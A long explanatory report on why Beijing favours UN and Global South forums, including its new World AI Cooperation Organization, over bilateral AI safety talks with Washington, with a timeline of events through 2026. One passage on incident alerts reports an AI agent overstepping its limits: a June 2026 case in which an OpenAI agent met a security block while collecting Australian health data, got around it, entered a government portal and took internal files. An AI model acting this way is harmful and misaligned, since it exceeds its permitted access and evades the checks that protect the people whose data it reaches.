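# China's preference for UN and Global South forums over bilateral AI talks with Washington

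## The two routes for AI safety cooperation

AI safety cooperation between states is the work governments do together to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system. Chinese officials say most of this work belongs in multilateral forums (those open to many states), led by the United Nations. They link it to help for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, among which China counts itself. Many Chinese scholars agree. Other Chinese experts argue that the gravest dangers come from systems only China and the United States can build, so Beijing needs a bilateral channel with Washington, either direct talks or a standing line of communication. In 2026 the Chinese government pursued both routes. It founded an international AI organization in Shanghai in July and agreed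 with the Trump administration in September on a government dialogue about AI.

### What governments can do together

The least demanding form of cooperation is a shared assessment of risk, in which governments try to agree on which dangers are real and how to measure them. Suppose a US company and a Chinese one each test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Unless they ask similar questions and score the answers the same way, neither government can tell whose model is more dangerous. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has proposed technical exchanges on such tests and talks on terminology, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion from May 2026. The two governments planned to share testing methods at Shenzhen that November, according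 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a good test also shows what a model can do, and governments are reluctant to share that knowledge.

Common rules go further, because they tell developers or governments how to behave. They can be legally binding, as in a treaty, or only political, as in the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed at a British summit in November 2023. Rules can also apply before anything has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin column on what Beijing and Washington should discuss next, Gilad Abiri wrote that incident reports come into play only after a problem has occurred, so the natural next subject is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

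An incident alert is a message from one government to another that an AI system has malfunctioned, escaped its limits or done damage abroad. It matters most in the minutes when the other government does not know what is happening. Xiao warns that a state could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on a possible turning point in US–China relations over AI, drew a comparison with the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two Cold War governments opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The same programme recounted an incident that a line between Beijing and Washington would not have covered, because the government that needed the warning was Australia's. In June 2026 an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) from the US company OpenAI was collecting Australian health data when it met a security block. It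 found a way around the block, entered a government health portal and took internal files.

Limits on military use of AI have so far been narrow. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to verify this. Verification would be hard because satellites can't photograph software inside a command system. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that the two sides look for mutually acceptable red lines instead.

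The other route is capacity building, which means providing training, computing power, models, data and advice that help a country use and govern AI. Much of this is development aid and is less directly related to safety than a hotline, but it still has a bearing on it. A health ministry with nobody able to test a diagnostic model has to rely on the seller's claims, and a government without trained investigators may never notice that an AI agent has accessed its servers.

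### Many states or two

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, but its resolutions on AI are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but China and the United States can each veto its resolutions. The UN route therefore cannot compel either of the two countries that matter most. But it gives states with no AI industry a say, and a rule that most of the world has accepted is awkward to flout.

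The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is part of the multilateral route but is not a UN body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body whose agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Chinese officials often mention the UN and WAICO together, which can obscure the difference in Beijing's role. Beijing proposed WAICO and hosts it, but is one of several large members at the UN.

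Two governments talking alone can move faster and share things they would never show 193 delegations. Bilateral talks suit direct risk reduction, the steps two governments take with each other to make an AI accident, misuse or misreading less likely. But they depend on the state of the relationship. A dispute over chips or Taiwan can end the meetings, and there is no third party to keep them going.

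The case for bilateral talks rests on who builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. US companies kept a narrow lead over Chinese ones, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and they still dominated advanced AI chips. One contributor to that exchange disagreed about the size of the lead and thought the gap in model capability was widening. Either way, the leading developers are in the United States and China. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too destabilizing for cybersecurity to release publicly. Chinese officials sought access but did not get it, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also went weeks without an invitation.

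The two routes can also be combined. Sun would extend the US–China understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the UN. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, wants talks with Washington on incident reporting and model evaluation, and also insists that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Few people in this debate would give up either route entirely, but they disagree about which should come first and how much weight each should get.

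Both routes include official talks, known as Track 1, and unofficial talks, known as Track 2. Track 1 officials can commit their governments, so they speak carefully, and their proposals are hard to withdraw. Track 2 brings together scholars, former officials and other private individuals, who have no authority to commit anyone. They can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise, find out what the other side means by a word such as "safety", and report back to their ministries. Track 2 can also continue when Track 1 has stopped. In China the two tracks are harder to tell apart, because most Track 2 participants work or have worked for state institutions. For example, Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is a former vice foreign minister.

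### October 2023 to December 2026

The dates of bilateral events up to September 2026 come from CCTV. Several of the multilateral dates appear in MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, and it chose the memo's quotations to show Beijing as willing to cooperate. The date China ratified the WAICO agreement comes from the legislature's decision approving it, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

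| Date | Multilateral forums | Bilateral channel |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China issues its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles | |
| November 2023 | China and the US sign the Bletchley Declaration | Xi and Biden meet near San Francisco; government AI talks follow from it |
| May 2024 | | Officials hold the first AI talks, in Geneva |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts China's resolution on capacity building | |
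| November 2024 | | Xi and Biden affirm human control over nuclear use, in Lima |
| July 2025 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan | |
| September 2025 | UN launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government AI talks |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue first meets, in Geneva; 29 states sign the WAICO agreement | |
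| September 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree on a US–China AI Dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | China ratifies the WAICO agreement (6 November) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (19 November) |
| December 2026 | | Next Trump–Xi meeting due mid-month, at the G20 summit in Miami |

The right-hand column is empty for eighteen months, from November 2024 to May 2026. In that time China published the Action Plan, which calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. US policy, as well as Chinese preference, helps explain the gap. ChinaFile's contributors recall that the Trump administration began in 2025 by opposing restrictions on its leading AI companies and changed its tone only after Mythos, so for much of the period Beijing had no obvious partner for talks about limits.

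Which route should come first depends on the risk. The choice is fairly easy for some issues: Washington and Beijing can decide between themselves what to keep out of their nuclear launch systems, while training regulators in Kenya is a task for wider forums. It is harder for risks such as an agent that nobody can shut down, a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen, or a powerful model that anyone can download, because companies in the two countries build most of the systems that could cause such harm, but people everywhere are exposed to it.

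### Who speaks in China, and how to read them

Xi's own words carry the most weight because ministries, scholars and newspapers repeat them, so official accounts of his meetings deserve close reading, preferably beside the American version. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The account from the state news agency Xinhua says Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Commitments that both governments have put in writing are safer to rely on. In September, both published nearly identical sentences on the new dialogue and the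 incident channel, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The main difference was that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", its name for AI.

The Foreign Ministry states policy and does not argue about it. It repeats the same phrases for years, so a new one is worth noticing. On 16 November 2026, a journalist asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and not a field for closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Seven weeks earlier, China had called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Both statements are policy. Mao was objecting to a US-led group of states, not rejecting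 talks with Washington. The ministry also does not always handle the negotiations. After the May summit, Cai's centre at Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that the two sides' trade teams were now the main coordinators on AI.

State think tanks have close ties to the government and write much of their work for officials in unpublished reports. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. Foreign analysts usually link the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) to the Ministry of State Security. When such a body publishes a view, that suggests the view is permissible and perhaps under discussion, but not that anyone in power has adopted it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Academy, called for reviving Track 1 talks on AI, and four months later the two presidents agreed to hold them. Zhao may have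 influenced that decision or known it was likely, but he may have done neither.

University centres such as those at Tsinghua and Fudan produce the most detailed proposals, and their scholars are the Chinese experts whom foreigners in this field meet most often. It is harder to judge how close these scholars are to decision-making. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is about right in cautioning that their views are not official policy but help shape the domestic debate.

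State media show which message the authorities want to spread, and to whom. Just before Trump arrived in May, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety as a challenge China and the United States share, which signaled to lower officials and editors that the subject was welcome. The same outlets are unreliable on American motives. Asia Times found that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. But the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks, before China formed those partnerships.

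Hardly anyone in these institutions will write that the government has chosen the wrong route. They work for the state, the Party supervises what they publish, and a scholar who offends can lose a post or permission to travel. The UN-first position is also associated with Xi, who personally announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, so an attack on it would look like an attack on him. Experts who stay on good terms with officials can also make the same case to them in private, where it may do more good.

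Disagreement therefore appears as a difference in emphasis. A CICIR essay of May 2026 argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries toward an effective governance framework. That leaves a role for the UN but gives the lead to two governments rather than treating the UN as the main channel. Criticism of China may also be phrased as criticism of both countries, as when Cai writes that each side's pursuit of security through technological advantage may leave both less secure. Such sentences may not signal dissent, however. Cai may believe equally in the Global South's claim to a seat and in the need for talks with Washington, and a scholar who repeats the official line may think it correct.

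## The Chinese case for the United Nations and the Global South

China's official position comes from a few texts that its diplomats often quote. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN mission forwarded it to the UN Secretary-General with a covering note, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

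China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles without deadlines or obligations. The ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control, that testing should depend on the level of risk, and that major countries especially should be prudent about military uses. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI.

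Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its thirteen items concern development, such as data centres, energy, open-source software and the use of AI in industry and health care. Item 11, on carrying out a UN agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact, proposes taking the UN as the "main channel" while closing the digital divide and building a fair system of digital governance. Item 10, on AI safety, covers risk assessment, information sharing and emergency response but doesn't mention the UN. The plan therefore falls slightly short of proving that Beijing wants the UN to run AI safety, though item 11 also supports a UN scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue and includes safe development among their subjects.

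Chinese diplomats have since broadened the phrase. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, told a briefing on 31 July 2026 that Beijing regards the UN as both the "main channel" and "main platform" for governing AI worldwide (China Daily, 2026). On 24 November, six months after Beijing had agreed to hold government AI talks with Washington, he urged the Security Council to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology in general, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

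Xi gave his fullest statement in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for "true multilateralism" and for recognition of the UN's "important role", which is milder than "main channel". The difference probably doesn't matter, since Foreign Ministry officials went back to the stronger phrase within weeks. Xi also asked governments to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep refining measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She was less sure that he meant the term as AI safety researchers do, because in Chinese policy "control" can also refer to political control or to a preference for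 domestic technology.

### Legitimacy

AI systems cross borders, so rules about them have to apply in many countries. Governments are slow to enforce rules that others wrote. The UN is the only body where almost every government has a seat, so governments should write the rules there.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, made this argument in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. He said that the UN's 193 members give it convening power and legitimacy, and that a country that refuses to implement a UN measure will face moral condemnation. He did not suggest that the UN could compel any country to comply, and it is unclear whether condemnation would sway Washington.

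Officials talk more about the states that other arrangements leave out. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and he objected to imposing rules on others, as Zhang (2024) reported for China Daily. At a UN event in Xi'an in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, called the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative international organization (Sun, 2026).

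This argument is relevant to safety, at least where a rule fails unless nearly every country follows it. For example, governments might want to withdraw a downloadable model after finding that it helps people make pathogens. If only China and the United States took it down, it would stay available from a server in a third country, whose government would have little reason to act if it had never agreed to the rule. The argument is much less relevant to incident alerts, because the consent of 193 states does not help a government quickly reach someone on duty in another country.

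China's case also contains a tension over timing. In the Initiative, the ministry favoured consensus and a "gradual approach", but Xi wants a consensus-based framework "at an early date". Xue said that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami" while lawmaking has to be cautious and deliberate, so governance tends to lag behind. He was talking about governments in general, but the problem is surely worse when 193 of them are seeking consensus.

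### Equality

The argument from equality covers both access to AI and the right to make rules for it. Xi's premise was that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". It also affects every country, including those that build none. If both are true, no group of rich states is entitled to keep AI to itself or to govern it alone. Xi warned of a "new historical injustice", in which poor countries miss this technological revolution as many of them missed earlier ones.

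Chinese diplomats have made this complaint in similar terms for years. In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, Fu's predecessor Zhang Jun told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct others, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. In May 2026, Fu said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He used nearly the same words at the Security Council on 23 September, and CCTV reported that he also accused "individual great powers" of seeking digital hegemony that day.

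Exclusive clubs for AI governance do exist. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that names the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which the large rich democracies agreed principles for AI developers, and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. China belongs to neither. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recalls that a few months after the Geneva talks of 2024, the United States convened a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. For a Chinese official, this is strong evidence of exclusion, because the meeting was about safety and China is one of the two countries that build the most capable systems.

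"Equality" covers two demands, a voice in making rules and access to products, which affect safety differently. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 that digital sovereignty means a country may choose its AI products without pressure to take sides, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). In practice, that includes the right to buy Chinese products even when Washington would prefer otherwise.

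Fu also tried to tie access to safety. In Xinhua's Chinese report of his September speech, he argued that forcing countries to pick sides will split technical standards and leave systems that can't work together, creating hidden dangers for everyone's security. The argument has some merit, because if two blocs test models in incompatible ways, a warning from one may be of little use to the other. But common standards don't require open markets, and two governments could agree on a test while banning each other's chatbots. The demand for equality is mostly about status and development. The part that bears on safety is the demand for a voice, because countries that suffer from an AI accident may know things about it that the builders don't.

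### Development as part of security

Sun compared development and security to the two wings of a bird and said that without security, development is out of the question. The case for capacity building also depends on the converse, that a country can't be secure without development. The argument is roughly that every country will use AI, but many developing countries lack the testers, computers and investigators to manage its risks. Since criminals and terrorists can operate from wherever oversight is weakest, and the damage will spread, helping those countries would make everyone safer.

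No single Chinese text sets out all the steps, but most of them appear in one text or another. The ministry's Initiative describes a gap in "governance capacity" as well as in AI itself. Item 12 of the ministry's Action Plan asks the leading AI countries to help developing ones with, among other things, platforms through which states would recognize each other's safety assessments. In the September speech, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, partly to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. The steps are also easier to connect in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a speaker can move from faulty software to crime to national defence without changing terms.

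Whether the argument is about safety depends on what help China offers. In Shanghai Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. The training could include testing and incident response, but if the places were spread evenly over the 130 or so developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. The application centres are about using AI. MAZU may well save lives by warning people of storms, but it does not address risks from AI.

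The recipients, too, speak mainly of development. At Fu's July briefing, Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said that computing power is the binding constraint for most African countries. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said that developing countries need the data, models and tools to build and adapt AI themselves, not just finished products. These are reasonable requests, and meeting them would, as a by-product, help a country test a model it had bought. But in China Daily's account, neither man presented them as safety measures. The argument that building capacity improves safety is sound in principle, but so far it applies to only a small part of what China offers.

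### Distrust of Washington

The argument from distrust starts with American behaviour. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips in the name of national security while asking China to talk about AI safety. Limits on AI development would favour whichever country is ahead, because they would preserve its lead. Talks on American terms might therefore lead China to accept the disadvantage that export controls are meant to impose. On this view, China should prefer a forum where Washington is one of many participants, or insist on equal terms if it does talk to Washington alone.

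Xi himself linked AI safety to national security when he asked governments to keep AI under human control and, directly afterwards, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to CCTV, warned more bluntly before the September 2026 talks that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

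That month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down, and Chinese commentators took it as confirmation. Amodei had also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which he accuses Chinese labs of doing. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, gathered reactions for the Communist Party tabloid Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader whose advantage is shrinking wants "everyone else to slow down". Ma doesn't consider that Amodei may fear both the technology and China. Still, Chinese observers have reason to notice that the same person is asking for a slowdown and for tighter controls on China.

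Some Americans describe the aim of AI talks much as the Chinese fear it. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration but no longer speaks for the government, wants to pair safety talks with tighter export controls that expand the American lead "as much as possible". Washington could then write the AI regulations it thinks best and push China to adopt them, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already objected to this kind of plan in May 2026, writing that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

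Xue Lan's July interview is not enough to add him to this list. He said of the United States that "there is little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", but he was talking about American leadership in the world at large and did not say that talks with Washington were pointless. His interviewer had asked whether any country besides China had made comparable high-level declarations or taken comparable action on global AI governance. Xue replied that few had, that he would not comment further on the United States, and that China's leadership mattered all the more as a result. In the same interview, he said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models, and he named loss of control as the most worrying kind of risk. Together, those two remarks could equally support talks with Washington.

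Distrust is a better reason to set conditions on talks than to avoid them. A government that suspects a trap can refuse particular terms, ask for reciprocity and keep chips out of the discussion, and still want to know when an American system has gone wrong. The state newspaper China Daily treated the two attitudes as compatible in its editorial *Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (October 2026), which held that the two countries must talk about safety even while they disagree on important points. The argument is mainly about China's economic position and its standing as an equal. It matters for safety only because Chinese officials are unlikely to honour for long an agreement they see as a way to hold China back.

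### What Beijing stands to gain

Beijing can believe all of this and also benefit from it. Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University and a consultant to the UN's development programme, makes the most developed case that self-interest explains China's position better than belief does. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment in May, argues that Beijing used to seek influence abroad by exporting equipment and the technical standards that came with it, and is now trying to rewrite the rules and institutions as well. Basu thinks the two efforts support each other, with training and technology expanding China's material power and UN resolutions making its state-centred approach to AI look normal.

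The UN suits this purpose because developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly. Basu expects Beijing to settle positions with friendly governments in WAICO and then bring them to the UN. China also co-chairs, with Zambia, a UN group on AI capacity building that includes about eighty countries and UN entities. The General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution by consensus, so Beijing didn't need to win a vote. The resolution links AI with development and national sovereignty, and later texts can build on it. Basu goes too far in writing that China increasingly believes it can control the UN, because its veto only lets it block Security Council resolutions and it still has to persuade other states in the General Assembly.

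Access to markets is China's most obvious interest in the Global South. In *South-South cooperation*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Tao (2025) notes that developing countries are generally more open to Chinese technology than Europe or the United States. Tao's examples include a centre that is helping Laos build its own language model, a laboratory that supported a Malaysian model compliant with Islamic law, and a joint project with Brazil on farm machinery. Such projects build local skills and bring in customers for DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips and cloud services. By July 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency"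 on Chinese AI, especially while there are no cheap open American alternatives.

American policy makes the Chinese offer look better. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as a hindrance to winning the AI race. A year later in New Delhi, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that Washington wanted the world to use American AI at every layer, starting with the chips. The administration has also cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left international bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition. Without giving up much, Beijing can present itself as the power that stayed committed to international cooperation.

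Influence over norms is the hardest gain to measure and the one that worries Basu most. Basu argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to strengthen state control, and that a Chinese company's model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest wherever people use it. The Initiative offers some support for this reading. Under it, suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws, terms that a government that censors its citizens could easily accept. But it also contains commitments on privacy and against discrimination by ethnicity or belief, and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. Other governments can quote this language back to Beijing, even if critics dismiss it as empty.

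Basu doubted that this would win over the Global South, and wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. Eight weeks later, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement. Basu's broader argument, that developing countries prefer to deal with China, Europe and the United States all at once, holds up better, since most of them did not sign.

### The Chinese reply and the evidence that could settle it

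Chinese officials and scholars deny some of these motives and see nothing wrong with others. When asked what China's AI sector would gain from helping the Global South, Xue said "the benefits flow both ways". He expects Chinese companies to find work building infrastructure, and says new uses invented in other countries may come back to China. He sees nothing embarrassing in this as long as the work follows market principles, and he is right that a seller can profit without cheating the buyer. Buyers may also want Chinese AI for reasons unrelated to Beijing's motives for supplying it. Xue's interviewer mentioned an Ethiopian delegate who valued it because it supports Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users.

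Xue called it "a complete misconception" that China's new organization, WAICO, is meant to replace the UN in some areas. Fu told his July briefing that it would complement the UN's work through capacity building, policy dialogue and technical cooperation, and that any country may join. The Foreign Ministry had been vaguer. When a journalist asked on 17 July how WAICO relates to the UN's own AI bodies, the spokesperson listed UN measures that China had supported but did not say how the work would be divided (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). The UN's leaders have been friendly but a little cautious. In Shanghai, Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's Initiative. Two weeks later, his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

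Beijing would mostly act the same way whether it was motivated by principle or by interest, so speeches and friendly resolutions are poor evidence of which it is. Better evidence comes from cases where following the principle would put Beijing at a disadvantage, or where its interest changed and its policy did not.

Zhang Jun complained of exclusive clubs in July 2023, under Biden, so Beijing did not invent the argument to exploit Trump's unpopularity. Self-interest could still explain it, because Washington had begun restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts intent on getting the export controls lifted. If that is accurate, access to technology mattered more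 to Beijing in those talks than safety did.

Beijing's choice of institutions also suggests self-interest. In 2023 it supported talks within the UN framework on a body to govern AI, but in 2026 it founded one outside the UN, which it hosts in Shanghai. Xue's explanation is that the UN supplies legitimacy, but many issues also need concrete action. That may be true, but if Beijing's only concern were the UN's lack of capacity, it could have funded more of it in Geneva.

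Xi's attention to safety may reflect concern about the dangerous systems China has recently acquired, a wish to reassure foreign customers, or both. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant matter while their own models lagged, and gave it higher priority as those models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open which motive explains the shift.

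Better evidence would come from rules that bind China itself. In the Initiative, Beijing called for AI that others can review, monitor and trace. If it let the UN's scientific panel examine the strongest Chinese models before release and publish the findings, while American companies refused the same request, it would be hard to keep attributing China's position to advantage alone. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests a political test, which is whether Beijing would support the language model Taiwan is building on Taiwanese government data and minority languages. She can't imagine that it would, however often it calls for respect for other cultures.

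China's open models may also become a test of its case to developing countries. Beijing has told these countries for three years that nobody should put up barriers to AI, and its free models are the most useful thing it has given them. Arcesati notes media reports that China may now restrict foreign access to some of these models, either because it worries about their risks or because it wants to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If it does, it will have to explain to the Global South why its own barriers are acceptable, and the countries that lose access will know whether it consulted them first.

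## The capacity-building plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China began building institutions for this policy inside the UN. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, published its own action plan and formed a group of interested delegations in New York. In 2025 it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is outside the UN system and had 38 founding members by November 2026.

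### The 2024 resolution, the action plan and the Group of Friends

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China drafted it, more than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. China had been among the more than 120 co-sponsors of an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly adopted that March.

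In the resolution's operative clauses, the General Assembly encouraged governments to help developing countries through training, joint research and technology transfers on mutually agreed terms. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats can cite that phrase against American chip controls, though Washington evidently thought it vague enough to accept. The resolution covers only non-military AI and, like the Assembly's other AI resolutions, is not binding.

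That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting in New York that China held with Zambia. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the plan aimed to bridge the AI and digital divides and let the Global South benefit equitably. In much of the plan, China says it is willing to cooperate in areas such as digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, and data. The plan also has a heading on keeping AI safe and controllable. Its easiest promise to check is a small one, to provide ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

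Officials have since reported activity but not results. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, told a news conference that China had held regular exchanges and training programmes to help developing countries fill gaps in technology, talent and governance capacity. China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026), which reported the event, cites no figures from Zhou for courses or trainees. China probably met so modest a target, but his remarks don't show whether it held all ten, or whether any of them taught people to test a model.

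The Group of Friends, which China and Zambia launched in December 2024, is the loosest of these arrangements. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal group of delegations with a shared interest in a subject. It has no founding treaty, and joining it creates no legal duties, which helps explain why this one drew about eighty countries and UN entities. The co-chairs can call meetings and shape the agenda. For Beijing, an African co-chair also makes the project harder to dismiss as purely Chinese. Caixin Global reported that work on WAICO sped up after the two countries promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters.

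### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, but mainly argued that AI governance was fragmented, so countries needed a framework and rules that most of them could accept. An obvious objection is that a new organization adds to the fragmentation. Li's argument works only if WAICO attracts the states that now belong to rival arrangements, or if it leaves rule-making to a body that already includes them.

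Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. He wanted WAICO to provide "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). This was the most ambitious description of WAICO's work that Chinese leaders gave before the signing, because rules and standards can change what a company must do before it sells a model, which training courses usually can't.

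At the June 2026 news conference, Wang said that China was accelerating preparations, and Zhou repeated that Beijing supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Four weeks later, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai. No country had formally announced that it would join before that day, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which drew on Reuters.

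### The founding agreement

The fullest official description of WAICO in English is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry wrote that, under the agreement, WAICO promotes cooperation and global governance on AI to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its principles include "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a formula Beijing also uses for the Belt and Road.

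WAICO's commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter, such as keeping the peace, adds very little to its members' obligations, because they accepted those purposes when they joined the UN. The commitment also does not put WAICO under the UN's authority, just as NATO's founding treaty invokes the Charter's purposes without putting NATO under the UN.

Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that the agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Neither Xinhua nor the ministry described WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding, or said how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. Xinhua said members would respect sovereign equality, which suggests one vote each or decisions by consensus. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, by contrast, votes depend largely on capital, and China holds about a quarter of them. Equal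 votes may matter less in practice if one member provides most of WAICO's funding and computing power.

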